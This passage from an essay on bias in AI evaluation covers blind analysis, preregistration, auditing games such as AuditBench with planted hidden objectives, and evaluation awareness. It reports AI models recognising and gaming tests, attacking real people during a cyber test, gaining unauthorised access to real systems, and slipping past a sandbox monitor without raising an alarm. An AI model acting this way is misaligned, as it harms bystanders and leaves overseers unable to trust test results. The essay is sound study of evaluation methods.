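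2. The custodian picks 20 of the programs at random and shows the analysts everything that happened on them. The analysts use these to find broken tools and write the scoring program, then discard them.
3. For the other 180 programs, the custodian replaces the models' names with random codes and shuffles the 540 answers together.
4. The analysts decide which trials to exclude. They see the records of tool failures but not the answers or whether they passed.
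5. Graders settle doubtful cases, such as whether an accidental crash counts. They see one answer at a time, without the automatic mark.
6. The analysts freeze the scoring program, along with the rule for comparing the score with the threshold, and deposit a copy with the custodian.
7. The custodian runs the frozen program and first checks the older models. If their scores are close to 31% and 58%, the custodian unmasks everything, and the evaluator publishes the result.

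The older models provide what Junk and Lyons call a standard candle, a known signal that a sound analysis should find again. If the older model that scored 31% now scores 45%, something is wrong. The custodian tells the analysts only that the check failed, and they look for the fault while the new model's score is still hidden. In the earlier example, when the evaluator dropped 12 broken trials, the score rose from 42% to 44.7%, which brought the 50% threshold within the margin of error. In the blind version, the analysts can guess that dropping a broken trial will raise some model's score, but they don't know which model's.

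Discarding 20 programs widens the 95% margin of error only slightly, from about 6.8 percentage points to 7.2 at a score of 42%. The extra runs and the custodian's time are a bigger burden, especially on long tasks.

### How the answer leaks out

An AI score is a count, like the number of neutrons at Sudbury, so it is hard to hide from anyone who sees the individual results. Adding a secret constant to the percentage would be pointless, because anyone who sees that a model passed 76 of the 180 programs can calculate its score of 42%. The custodian could hide the true count as the Sudbury physicists did, by holding back an unknown share of the answers and mixing in others already known to be right or wrong. The planted answers would also show how often the graders make mistakes.

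The codes can also reveal which model is which. If all of a model's answers carry the same code, and everyone expects the new model to be the best, the code with the most passes probably belongs to the new model. The custodian could give every answer a different code, but then the analysts might not notice that a tool kept failing for only one model. BABAR's solution for its graphs suggests that the custodian could group the tool failures by model and leave out the passes, so that the analysts see the fault but not the score.

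Writing style is harder to disguise. A grader who uses these models every day may recognise one by the phrases it often uses, its layout or the length of its answers, and some answers include the model's name. The custodian can delete names and run code through a program that standardises its layout. Rewriting a prose answer is riskier, because it may change the quality the grader is supposed to judge. Google's LearnLM Team hid the models' identities in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, in which 189 educators role-played lessons with pairs of models and 206 experts judged which model had taught better. Hiding the names stops a judge from choosing a famous brand, but it doesn't help if she recognises the style.

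The custodian can measure this leak by asking graders to guess which of the three models wrote each answer. If they guessed at random, they would be right about 33 times in 100. If they are right 60 times, the blinding has partly failed, and the evaluator should say so when she publishes. Even then, the graders don't know the running total or how close the model is to the threshold, so they have less opportunity to push its score above or below the threshold.

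### What Google DeepMind's pilot hid

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, in which Google could not see the test questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Normally, an outside evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where they might end up in the training data of a later model. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the weights, which are worth a great deal of money.

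*Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), describes running the model on the questions inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint before sending anything in, and the code runs only after both have approved it.

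The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small one. AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, tested it with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in the local context. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from OpenMined, reports that Google DeepMind did not see the model's responses either. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but with a public model and public questions.

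Trask and colleagues admit several gaps in the pilot. Outsiders could not check some of Google's code because it was proprietary and rewriting it would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint, so the evaluators had to trust Google, the company they were testing, more than the design intends. Trask and colleagues do not report how the model scored, so the pilot shows that such a test is possible but not whether secrecy changes the result.

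In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the clinicians know who is getting the real treatment. Google's version instead protects the questions from contamination and makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for a particular test. But AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, and they knew whose model it was. If they expected Gemini to be safe or unsafe, the enclave would not have stopped that expectation from affecting a doubtful grade.

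The same technology could support a blind analysis, though, because an enclave could do much of the custodian's job. It could hold the key to the codes, run only the frozen scoring program and release only the final score. The chip's fingerprint would show that nobody had changed the program since it was approved.

### Searching for a planted objective

Blinding can keep an evaluator from steering her method, but showing that the method would find a dangerous model requires a known-answer test. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, which they called an auditing game. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts that one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model learned to exploit known biases in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams, who did not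 know the objective, then tried to discover it by testing the model's behaviour, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

Several teams found the objective and the particular biases involved. But their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This is discouraging for outside auditors if developers keep their training data private, though the result comes from only one model with one planted objective.

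In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour they trained four versions of a model, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. They then ran an AI agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. In each run the agent questioned the model and made ten guesses about what was hidden, and they counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

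| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus summaries from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation plus a second AI that writes many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Two of the three extra tools in the table made the agent worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still fail to help, because the agent hardly used the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from the evidence. An evaluator who tested the tools only by themselves would have missed this.

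The success rate also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool in the table succeeded up to 87% of the time on models that had learned it from documents describing it, but much less often on those that had learned it from example conversations. A known-answer test therefore measures how well a method finds the kinds of behaviour the organisers planted, and a harmful goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might not resemble any of them.

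AuditBench also differs from LIGO's exercise in that the agent knew every model had a hidden behavior, whereas LIGO's envelope might have been empty. This gave the agent no reason to report that a model was clean, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless one. Adding some unmodified models to the 56, without telling the agent how many, would test for that.

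## Writing the plan first and letting others repeat the test

Blind analysis needs a custodian and some way to keep the results out of sight. An evaluator who has neither can still limit her freedom to adjust the analysis by preregistering it, which means recording her questions, method and analysis plan before she sees the results. In the earlier example, she would write down which 200 programs the model must try to crash, how many attempts it gets, what counts as an accidental crash and what she will do with trials where a tool fails. She would also say whether the 50% threshold applies to the score or to the top of its margin of error. She can still change her mind later about the trials with tool failures, but anyone who compares the dated plan with the report will see that she did.

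Medical researchers have registered trials for decades, and psychologists took up the practice after they failed to repeat many of their own results. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) cites a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Vaccaro takes this as early evidence that the reform works. That may be right, but researchers who choose to preregister are probably more careful to begin with.

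### From the goal to the final report

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) adapts the practice to AI evaluation. Its protocol has six phases, and the evaluator files her plan at the end of the third. The paper illustrates the protocol with six cases. In the one invented case, police search recordings from airports and railway stations for particular faces, and the authorities are considering replacing their face recognition system, A, with a newer one, B.

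In the first phase, the team states its goal, which is to find out whether B is better than A, worse, or not clearly different on each measure. Someone else decides whether to replace A. The team also lists its resources (three people, 18 weeks and $100,000) and the main risks, such as not getting the recordings in time.

The second phase is the design. The team will take 1,000 hours of video from the previous year, with one snapshot per second, and look for 1,500 faces, ten for each of 150 combinations of gender, age group and race. Some belong to people known to have passed through, and others to people who should not appear. Both systems must run on their default settings, so nobody can tune one more carefully than the other. The plan also specifies the measures, including how often each system finds a face that is there and how often it correctly reports that one is absent.

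In the third phase, the team draws up a timetable and files the plan on a public website. The police, transport authorities, civil rights groups and outside experts then have two weeks to comment.

A statistician on the team would object to promising estimates within 1% for every measure, even for the smallest groups, because each of those groups has only ten faces. If a system recognises nine of the ten, the typical error on that 90% is more than nine percentage points. Extra snapshots of the same ten people would help very little, because a system that can't recognise someone in one snapshot will often fail on the next. At this stage the team can still find more faces or promise less precision.

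Carro and colleagues' example stops before the protocol's remaining phases, in which an evaluator collects and analyses the data, then files a final report alongside the plan, explaining every deviation. If the team could find only six suitable faces for one group, for instance, it would report the shortage and how it handled it.

In the fifth phase, the evaluator explores the data before running the planned analysis. She may then revise the plan or exclude some data if she documents her reasons. This is a weakness because by then she may be able to see which system is ahead. Readers will know that she changed the plan, but not whether she would have made the same change if the other system had been ahead.

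The other five cases are published studies that Carro and colleagues fitted to the protocol afterwards, and none had been registered in advance. In one, researchers looked for prompts that would make GPT-3 state falsehoods. The target in the reconstructed plan was more than 70% false statements, and the study reached 74%, but a reader can't tell whether anyone had that target in mind before the results came in. The cases show that the protocol suits many kinds of evaluation, but they don't show that it makes the results more reliable.

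### Thirty-one choices

Vaccaro is concerned with experiments that treat AI models as psychologists treat human volunteers, for instance to see whether a model bargains fairly or shares a human bias. She lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust until the expected result appears:

| Part of the experiment | Choices |
|---|---|
| Model | Family; version; randomness settings; computing budget; fine-tuned or base version |
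| Surroundings | Memory; tools; placement of instructions; number and roles of agents; timing and grouping of requests |
| Prompt | Wording; worked examples; length of context; retrieved documents; order of instructions |
| Design | Tasks; test items; number of samples |
| Answers | Rules for reading them; refusals; validity checks; retries |
| Analysis | Outcome measure; method of averaging; statistical test; adjustments for other factors; number of measures tried; exclusions |
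| Report | Which results to include; whether to present a chance finding as a prediction; whether to mention pilot studies |

*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a choice as trivial as adding or removing a colon in the required answer format can change a model's accuracy at sorting items into categories by up to 76 percentage points.

To show how the choices combine, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just heard. She used nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of one experiment. On the usual index, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Her results ran from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could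 therefore pick a defensible version and report that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. The researcher could even present the same result for three models from different companies as a robust finding.

A search like this would be prohibitively expensive with human volunteers, but with a model each extra version takes seconds and costs cents. The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that this makes preregistration pointless, since it is hard to see the benefit of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the same low cost makes the search easy to do and hard for readers to detect. A sceptic can rerun the experiment just as cheaply, which supports Horton's argument, but the sceptic has to suspect something first, and busy reviewers seldom try other versions.

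In Vaccaro's template for a plan, researchers give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and the rules for refusals and retries. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The plan can include decisions that depend on early results, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot run scores above 90%, as long as the rule is fixed in advance.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

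A doctor who registers a drug trial can't know the outcome, because the patients haven't taken the drug. A released AI model, however, will answer questions at any time. A researcher can run her whole experiment in private, keep the version that gives the result she wants, file it as her plan and run it again. The plan would truly be dated before the run she reports. Asking her to disclose earlier runs helps only if she is honest.

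In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to prevent p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until its result becomes statistically significant. The researcher develops her method on current models, files the plan along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs the experiment on the first qualifying model to be released. She can't have tried her prompts on that model before filing the plan, because it wasn't out yet.

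Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 reviews of scientific papers was written by a person or an AI. The reviews date from 2020, before language models were widely available to the public, so the share written by AI should be zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, so a claim that a diet had started between the two days would be false.

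They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. Some of the prompts hinted at the desired answer. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written in the review task, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time in the diary task. On the next model released, 17 of the 23 hacks in the review task and 32 of the 44 in the diary task failed, so the protocol would have stopped a little under three quarters of the hacks in each task.

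The team also followed its own advice, filing its plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had produced a false result on the previous model, but six of them did not produce one on Grok. Other configurations did, so a researcher who had waited for the new model without committing to a plan could still have found a hack.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks. According to Thomas and colleagues, a result based on all 100 pairs must reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of more than 180 results did, so most of the 44 hacks were random variation around 50%. About 24% of all the diary results reached the 53% mark, so a configuration picked at random would have missed it about 76% of the time. The hacks missed it on the next model 73% of the time. Finding a hack therefore gave a researcher almost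 no advantage on the next model. This counts in favour of the protocol, but the experiment is weak evidence of how well a strong hack would carry over. The review task suggests that some hacks do carry over, since 26% of them worked again on the next model, although only about 12% of all results reached the 3% mark.

A determined researcher could also improve her odds. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks when she registered the configuration that had worked best or most often so far, and at least half when she used only one company's models. She could file many plans in private and reveal only the one that worked, although one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicates. The wait between filing a plan and the next release is short, with a median of about ten days.

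A bigger limitation is that the method suits only studies that can use any capable model. A safety institute that has to judge whether one particular model is dangerous can't test a later model instead. But it could apply the same principle by filing its plan before the developer gives it access. The developer can use its models long before anyone else, so the release date offers no protection for its own tests.

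### A test that failed its own standard

Many AI evaluations use a language model to judge another model's answers. In September 2026, Zhu and Zhang reported in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* that such a judge had failed two reliability tests whose pass marks they had registered in advance. They had meant the tests as preparation for studying whether a judge can tell from a model's unfinished reasoning if its answer will be right, but the judge never got past them.

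In the first test, the judge estimated how likely each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was to be correct. Zhu and Zhang then repeated the questions and compared the two rankings of the solutions using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The plan required a median of at least 0.90, and they got 0.40. Yet the estimates typically changed by less than one percentage point. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so the judge gave them almost the same probability, and a tiny change was enough to reorder them.

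For the second test, Zhu and Zhang had the judge rank ten candidates in each of 100 requests, then sent the same requests again at least a day later. The plan required 99 identical rankings, and they got 78. Other measures made the judge look much better. Its first choice was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of pairs of candidates stayed in the same order. If they had chosen the measure after seeing these figures, they could truthfully have called the judge nearly stable. They reported a failure, and disclosed that they had settled part of the second plan only after seeing two early results.

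In follow-up tests, rankings repeated on the same day matched no more often than rankings from different days, so the delay did not cause the mismatches. The likely cause is that commercial services process many customers' requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. Four providers in three jurisdictions had similar problems.

Preregistration kept Zhu and Zhang from switching to a more favorable measure, but it also committed them to a bad plan. They had set both pass marks without measuring how much the judge's answers varied. They estimate that a pilot study with about 2% of the calls would have shown that neither mark was achievable.

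### The case against preregistration

The debate over preregistration predates the current models. Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed it for research on language-processing software in 2021, to discourage researchers from fishing for results and help them publish negative ones. Anders Søgaard, Daniel Hershcovich and Miryam de Lhoneux responded in 2023 with a dialogue that argued both sides. Among other possible drawbacks, they suggested that registration could push the field toward confirming hypotheses, make researchers less willing to take risks, tempt them to file plans just to claim an idea, and even increase p-hacking.

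The objection about exploration is serious because evaluators discover some of the most important things about AI models by accident. Vaccaro answers that researchers with a plan can still explore as long as they label it as exploration, and that a surprise becomes more convincing if a registered follow-up confirms it. That is right for most research, but in safety testing an unexpected dangerous behaviour may call for action before anyone has time for a follow-up. Carro and colleagues advise against using their protocol for purely exploratory work or under very tight deadlines, which rules out much of the testing companies do just before a launch.

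Plans can also be too vague. A plan to "exclude faulty trials" allows almost any exclusion if it doesn't define a fault. Cummins and colleagues cite studies from several fields which found that plans often lack detail and that researchers often depart from them, many without disclosing it. In one survey of reviewers for medical journals, only about a third had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. RegCheck, a tool from Cummins and colleagues, is meant to make checking easier. The user chooses what to compare, such as sample size or exclusions, and the software finds the relevant passages in the plan and the paper. A language model then judges whether the passages match, and the user sees the original wording next to the verdict.

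Writing the plan first and having others repeat the test won't help if the test is poor. An evaluator could register a plan to use a coding benchmark in which a third of the tasks are broken, follow the plan exactly, and publish a misleading score. Someone would have to examine the tasks, or measure the same ability in another way, to discover the problem.

### What another tester needs

A second tester can rerun the original evaluation or design a new one. A rerun with the same tasks and software will reveal a mistyped score or a lucky run, but it will repeat any fault in the tasks. A new test can expose such faults, as Harriot's measurements did for refraction. But if the two results differ, the testers need the details of the first evaluation to find out why.

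*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the minimum that evaluators should state: what the test is for, how they ran it, which version and settings of the model they used, how uncertain the result is, and any conflict of interest. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% range is 74 to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may not be better.

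If the evaluator publishes the result for each question, readers can see how the rival got its lead of four, which the two scores alone don't show. The rival might have solved 12 questions that the first model missed and missed 8 that the first model solved, a split that 20 coin tosses could easily produce. Or it might have solved everything the first model did and four more, which would be better evidence that it is the better model, though still not conclusive.

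Transcripts show how the model reached each answer, so another tester can look for cheating, refusals and broken tools. A list of exclusions lets her put the excluded trials back and see how much leaving them out changed the score. Settings let her run the same test, but Zhu and Zhang's experience shows that even an identical request to a model of the same name may get a different answer. Vaccaro therefore recommends keeping complete records of the model's inputs and outputs. Publishing the final code is not enough, since it doesn't show the versions the researcher tried and dropped.

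ISED advises evaluators to withhold methods for getting round a model's safeguards, questions about weapons or cyberattacks, and a large share of any test set that developers might train on. It suggests giving the public a general description, giving trusted bodies such as government institutes more detail, and telling developers which specific weaknesses they need to fix.

Keeping a test private makes its errors harder to find. Outsiders could find the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions, but a faulty answer key in a private test might go unnoticed for years. An evaluator can reduce this risk by letting a second institute check the private questions in confidence. If she publishes part of the test, a much higher score on that part than on the private part suggests contamination, provided the two parts are equally difficult.

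Plans can be sensitive too, since a developer may learn from a public one what to train for. Carro and colleagues allow an evaluator to register her plan privately with a trusted reviewer, who can later confirm that she followed it.

### An error in a cyber test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models worked without human help, with their safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network. The institute also disclosed that a setup error had given them more access at the start than intended.

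The extra access can only have made the task easier, so the perfect record may overstate how often the models would succeed from the intended starting point. The record is still strong evidence that they can carry out the rest of the attack. If the access only saved them a step they complete easily in other tests, the result hardly changes, but if it let them skip the hardest part, the institute would need to run the test again.

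The same applies to the comparison with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded on this network. The newer models' advantage is real if Sol had the same extra access. Otherwise, the error could account for part of the difference. Because the result covers only "every completed run", readers also need to know how many runs did not finish and why they stopped, since some may have failed.

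Another laboratory that built the network correctly but recorded fewer break-ins would know to check the starting access first. Without the disclosure, its staff might spend weeks looking for a mistake in their own work, or adjust their set-up until the models succeeded every time.

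## Where ancient optics and AI testing differ

Blind analysis, preregistration and shared records all guard against bias in the person doing the measuring, but not against changes in the thing being measured. Ptolemy didn't need that second protection because water bends a line of sight by the same amount whether or not anyone is looking, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

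### A model that may recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the institute's tests of models before release, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of cases in one test Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The report adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

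Awareness can give an impartial evaluator the result that everyone expected. Suppose she poses as a criminal and asks a model for help. The model would help 20% of real criminals, but it helps only 2% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of her trials, she will measure

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 2.7%

The evaluator may have followed a registered plan and graded every answer correctly, but her measured rate is still only about a seventh of the true one. Hiding the model's name from the graders would not help, because the model has already changed its answers by the time they see them. The developer hoped for a low rate, so nobody has much reason to look for a fault.

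She could count only the trials in which the model suspected nothing, but out of 1,000 trials that leaves about 40, with a typical error of six percentage points. She would also have to identify those trials, and models often don't mention their suspicions. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

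Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in six open models. They built a probe, a calculation on a model's internal activity that scores whether a prompt looks more like a test or an ordinary conversation. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe told them apart more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's scores hardly predicted which answers would show it. The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence of hidden awareness than it looks, because the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats, so the probe may have responded partly to style. The 70% figure also comes from whichever layer of each model worked best.

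A model can also suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. If it has the same suspicion in ordinary use and behaves the same way there, the test result is still a fair guide. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

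Suppressing the awareness is a more direct test. Anthropic tried this on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, by damping the internal signals linked to tests and monitoring. According to an online summary, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, the model became more willing to help with misuse, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. It still misbehaved less than two unmodified older Claude models. This suggests that awareness had made the model look better on misuse tests but had not hidden generally bad behavior.

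Awareness of being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cyber tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Otherwise, an evaluator who expects a safe model could check one-sidedly, excusing every attack as a game and taking every refusal at face value. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts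 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or to awareness of the test.

A model's awareness of being tested therefore makes drift more likely, especially in tests of how the model chooses to behave. An evaluator who can't rule it out may do best to give no verdict. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often.

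### No sine law for reasoning or danger

Historians can check Ptolemy's angles against the sine law, but nobody has a correct value to compare with a score for "reasoning" or "danger". Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests, since no one can observe a personality directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, the degree to which its score is evidence about the quality the tester cares about. The earlier test with 200 flawed programs has good construct validity if the models that crash the most programs are also the best at finding flaws in real software. Its validity is poor if the score mainly reflects how well the models follow the tester's instructions.

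For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

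A benchmark can mislead even when every answer in its key is correct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam whose writers choose easy numbers because calculators are banned. A model that does well on it may fail at similar problems with larger numbers.

The review's percentages are rough, because when two experts read the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. It also stops at conference papers from 2024 and leaves out the private tests that companies run before a launch.

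The UK institute's December findings show how much a success rate can depend on how it is defined. Models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment, while a monitor watched them. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But 凤凰网科技 notes that this leaves out the 64% of trials in which the model refused to try. Counting those trials lowers the figure to about 16%. The 45% is the better measure of whether the model can evade a monitor, and the 16% is closer to what would happen if it kept refusing in real use. If the earlier models refused less often, the gap between them and Mythos 5.2 would shrink or even vanish once every trial was counted.

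Researchers have no agreed way to measure evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six tests for it and found that their results were barely correlated.

When there is no true value to check results against, evaluators tend to rely on the trend. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and that a little extra information from Anthropic supported this. METR was open about the test's limits, but without an upper limit, the results are also consistent with a jump well above the trend.

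Thresholds for danger can be equally hard to define. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complains that it isn't clear what higher number would have crossed it.

The lack of a standard removes one cause of drift, because no accepted value, like Millikan's for the electron's charge, pulls new results toward it. But expected trends can also pull results toward them, and drift is much harder to show without a standard. Ptolemy's readings plainly ruled out a fixed proportion, but a company that believes its model is safe seldom gets results that contradict that belief so clearly.

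### Models replaced within months

Harriot could correct Ptolemy's table after more than fourteen centuries because water still bent light in the same way. AI models are replaced much sooner. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) came out on 9 June and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and Anthropic released version 5.1 in between. A laboratory that took three months to check a result for Mythos 5 would have finished after the model's successor appeared, when fewer people would have cared about a correction.

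Testers are also short of time and money because of rapid development and soaring computing costs, just as models become harder to measure, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Harriot needed nobody's permission to measure water, but Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). The institute did test Mythos 5.2 before its release two months later. Even testers with access may not know whether a model has changed since their last test, because companies disclose little about how often they update their models (Oxford AIGI, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, 2026).

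Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because anyone who keeps a copy can repeat a test years later. The short life of other models makes a correction less likely, though it doesn't make the first measurement more biased. A wrong score also matters for less time if people soon stop using the model, but the testing method usually stays in use longer. If a method makes every model look a little too safe, each new result will seem to confirm the last.

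### Theory, money and regulation

Ptolemy's expectation came from his beliefs about nature, and if Smith is right, he lost little more than a theory by giving up the fixed proportion. AI companies have more to lose. Truong and colleagues note that performance on leaderboards affects a company's market position, investment and attention from regulators. Its reputation also depends on the results, and a bad safety result can delay a product.

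Outside reviewers don't remove this pressure if they depend on the company's consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. The reviewers report that Anthropic did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. They expect different terms in future. But if a company did veto a review, readers might never learn that the review existed.

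These motives make drift more likely than Ptolemy's motives did, but they also make its direction easier to guess. Historians still disagree about what Ptolemy expected, whereas a developer's hopes for each test are usually obvious. Competitors and critics also have reason to look for errors, while hardly anyone in the second century stood to gain by rebuilding Ptolemy's disk.

### Transcripts and copies

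AI evaluators' clearest advantage over Ptolemy, who left no raw readings, is that they can keep every prompt, answer and action. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering records to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

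Without stored records, Anthropic could not have found the fourth incident seven months later. The company noticed the gap while preparing to show the records to outsiders. Most of those transcripts remain private, so readers have to trust the company's account of the search. They also have to trust Claude to recognise misconduct by other copies of Claude, although AI graders tend to favour output from their own model family. Complete records make drift easier to catch, but mostly when someone without a stake in the result can read them.

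Copying can make one result look like several. Witelo presented Ptolemy's figures as his own measurements, so later readers had two tables of the same data. AI reports can create a similar impression, even if everyone is honest. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself. It relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background knowledge about earlier models. Unlike Witelo, METR stated where its information came from. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) then described METR's work as external testing whose findings were consistent with the company's own assessment. A hurried reader could take the two assessments for independent measurements, although they share much of their evidence.

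Benchmarks also inherit material. About four in ten of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse earlier data, so a wrong answer can pass from one benchmark to the next. Copying spreads a result that has already drifted and makes it look better supported, but it doesn't cause the drift.

### What carries over

Ptolemy's case is a good guide to the mistakes people make when they measure. His disk was too coarse to rule out most of his adjusted values, and a coarse test likewise leaves AI evaluators room to adjust results toward what they expect. His worst entry was at the edge of his range, and scores for the strongest models on the longest tasks deserve similar suspicion.

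The way Ptolemy's error came to light is a poorer guide to AI testing. Harriot only had to measure more carefully, because his expectations could not change how water refracted light. If a model can detect that it is being tested, a second evaluator who repeats a test just as carefully may get the same misleading result as the first. The second evaluator also needs evidence of how the model behaves when nothing indicates a test. O'Brien recommends closer monitoring of models after release, and their behaviour in use is the closest thing the evaluator has to a new measurement.
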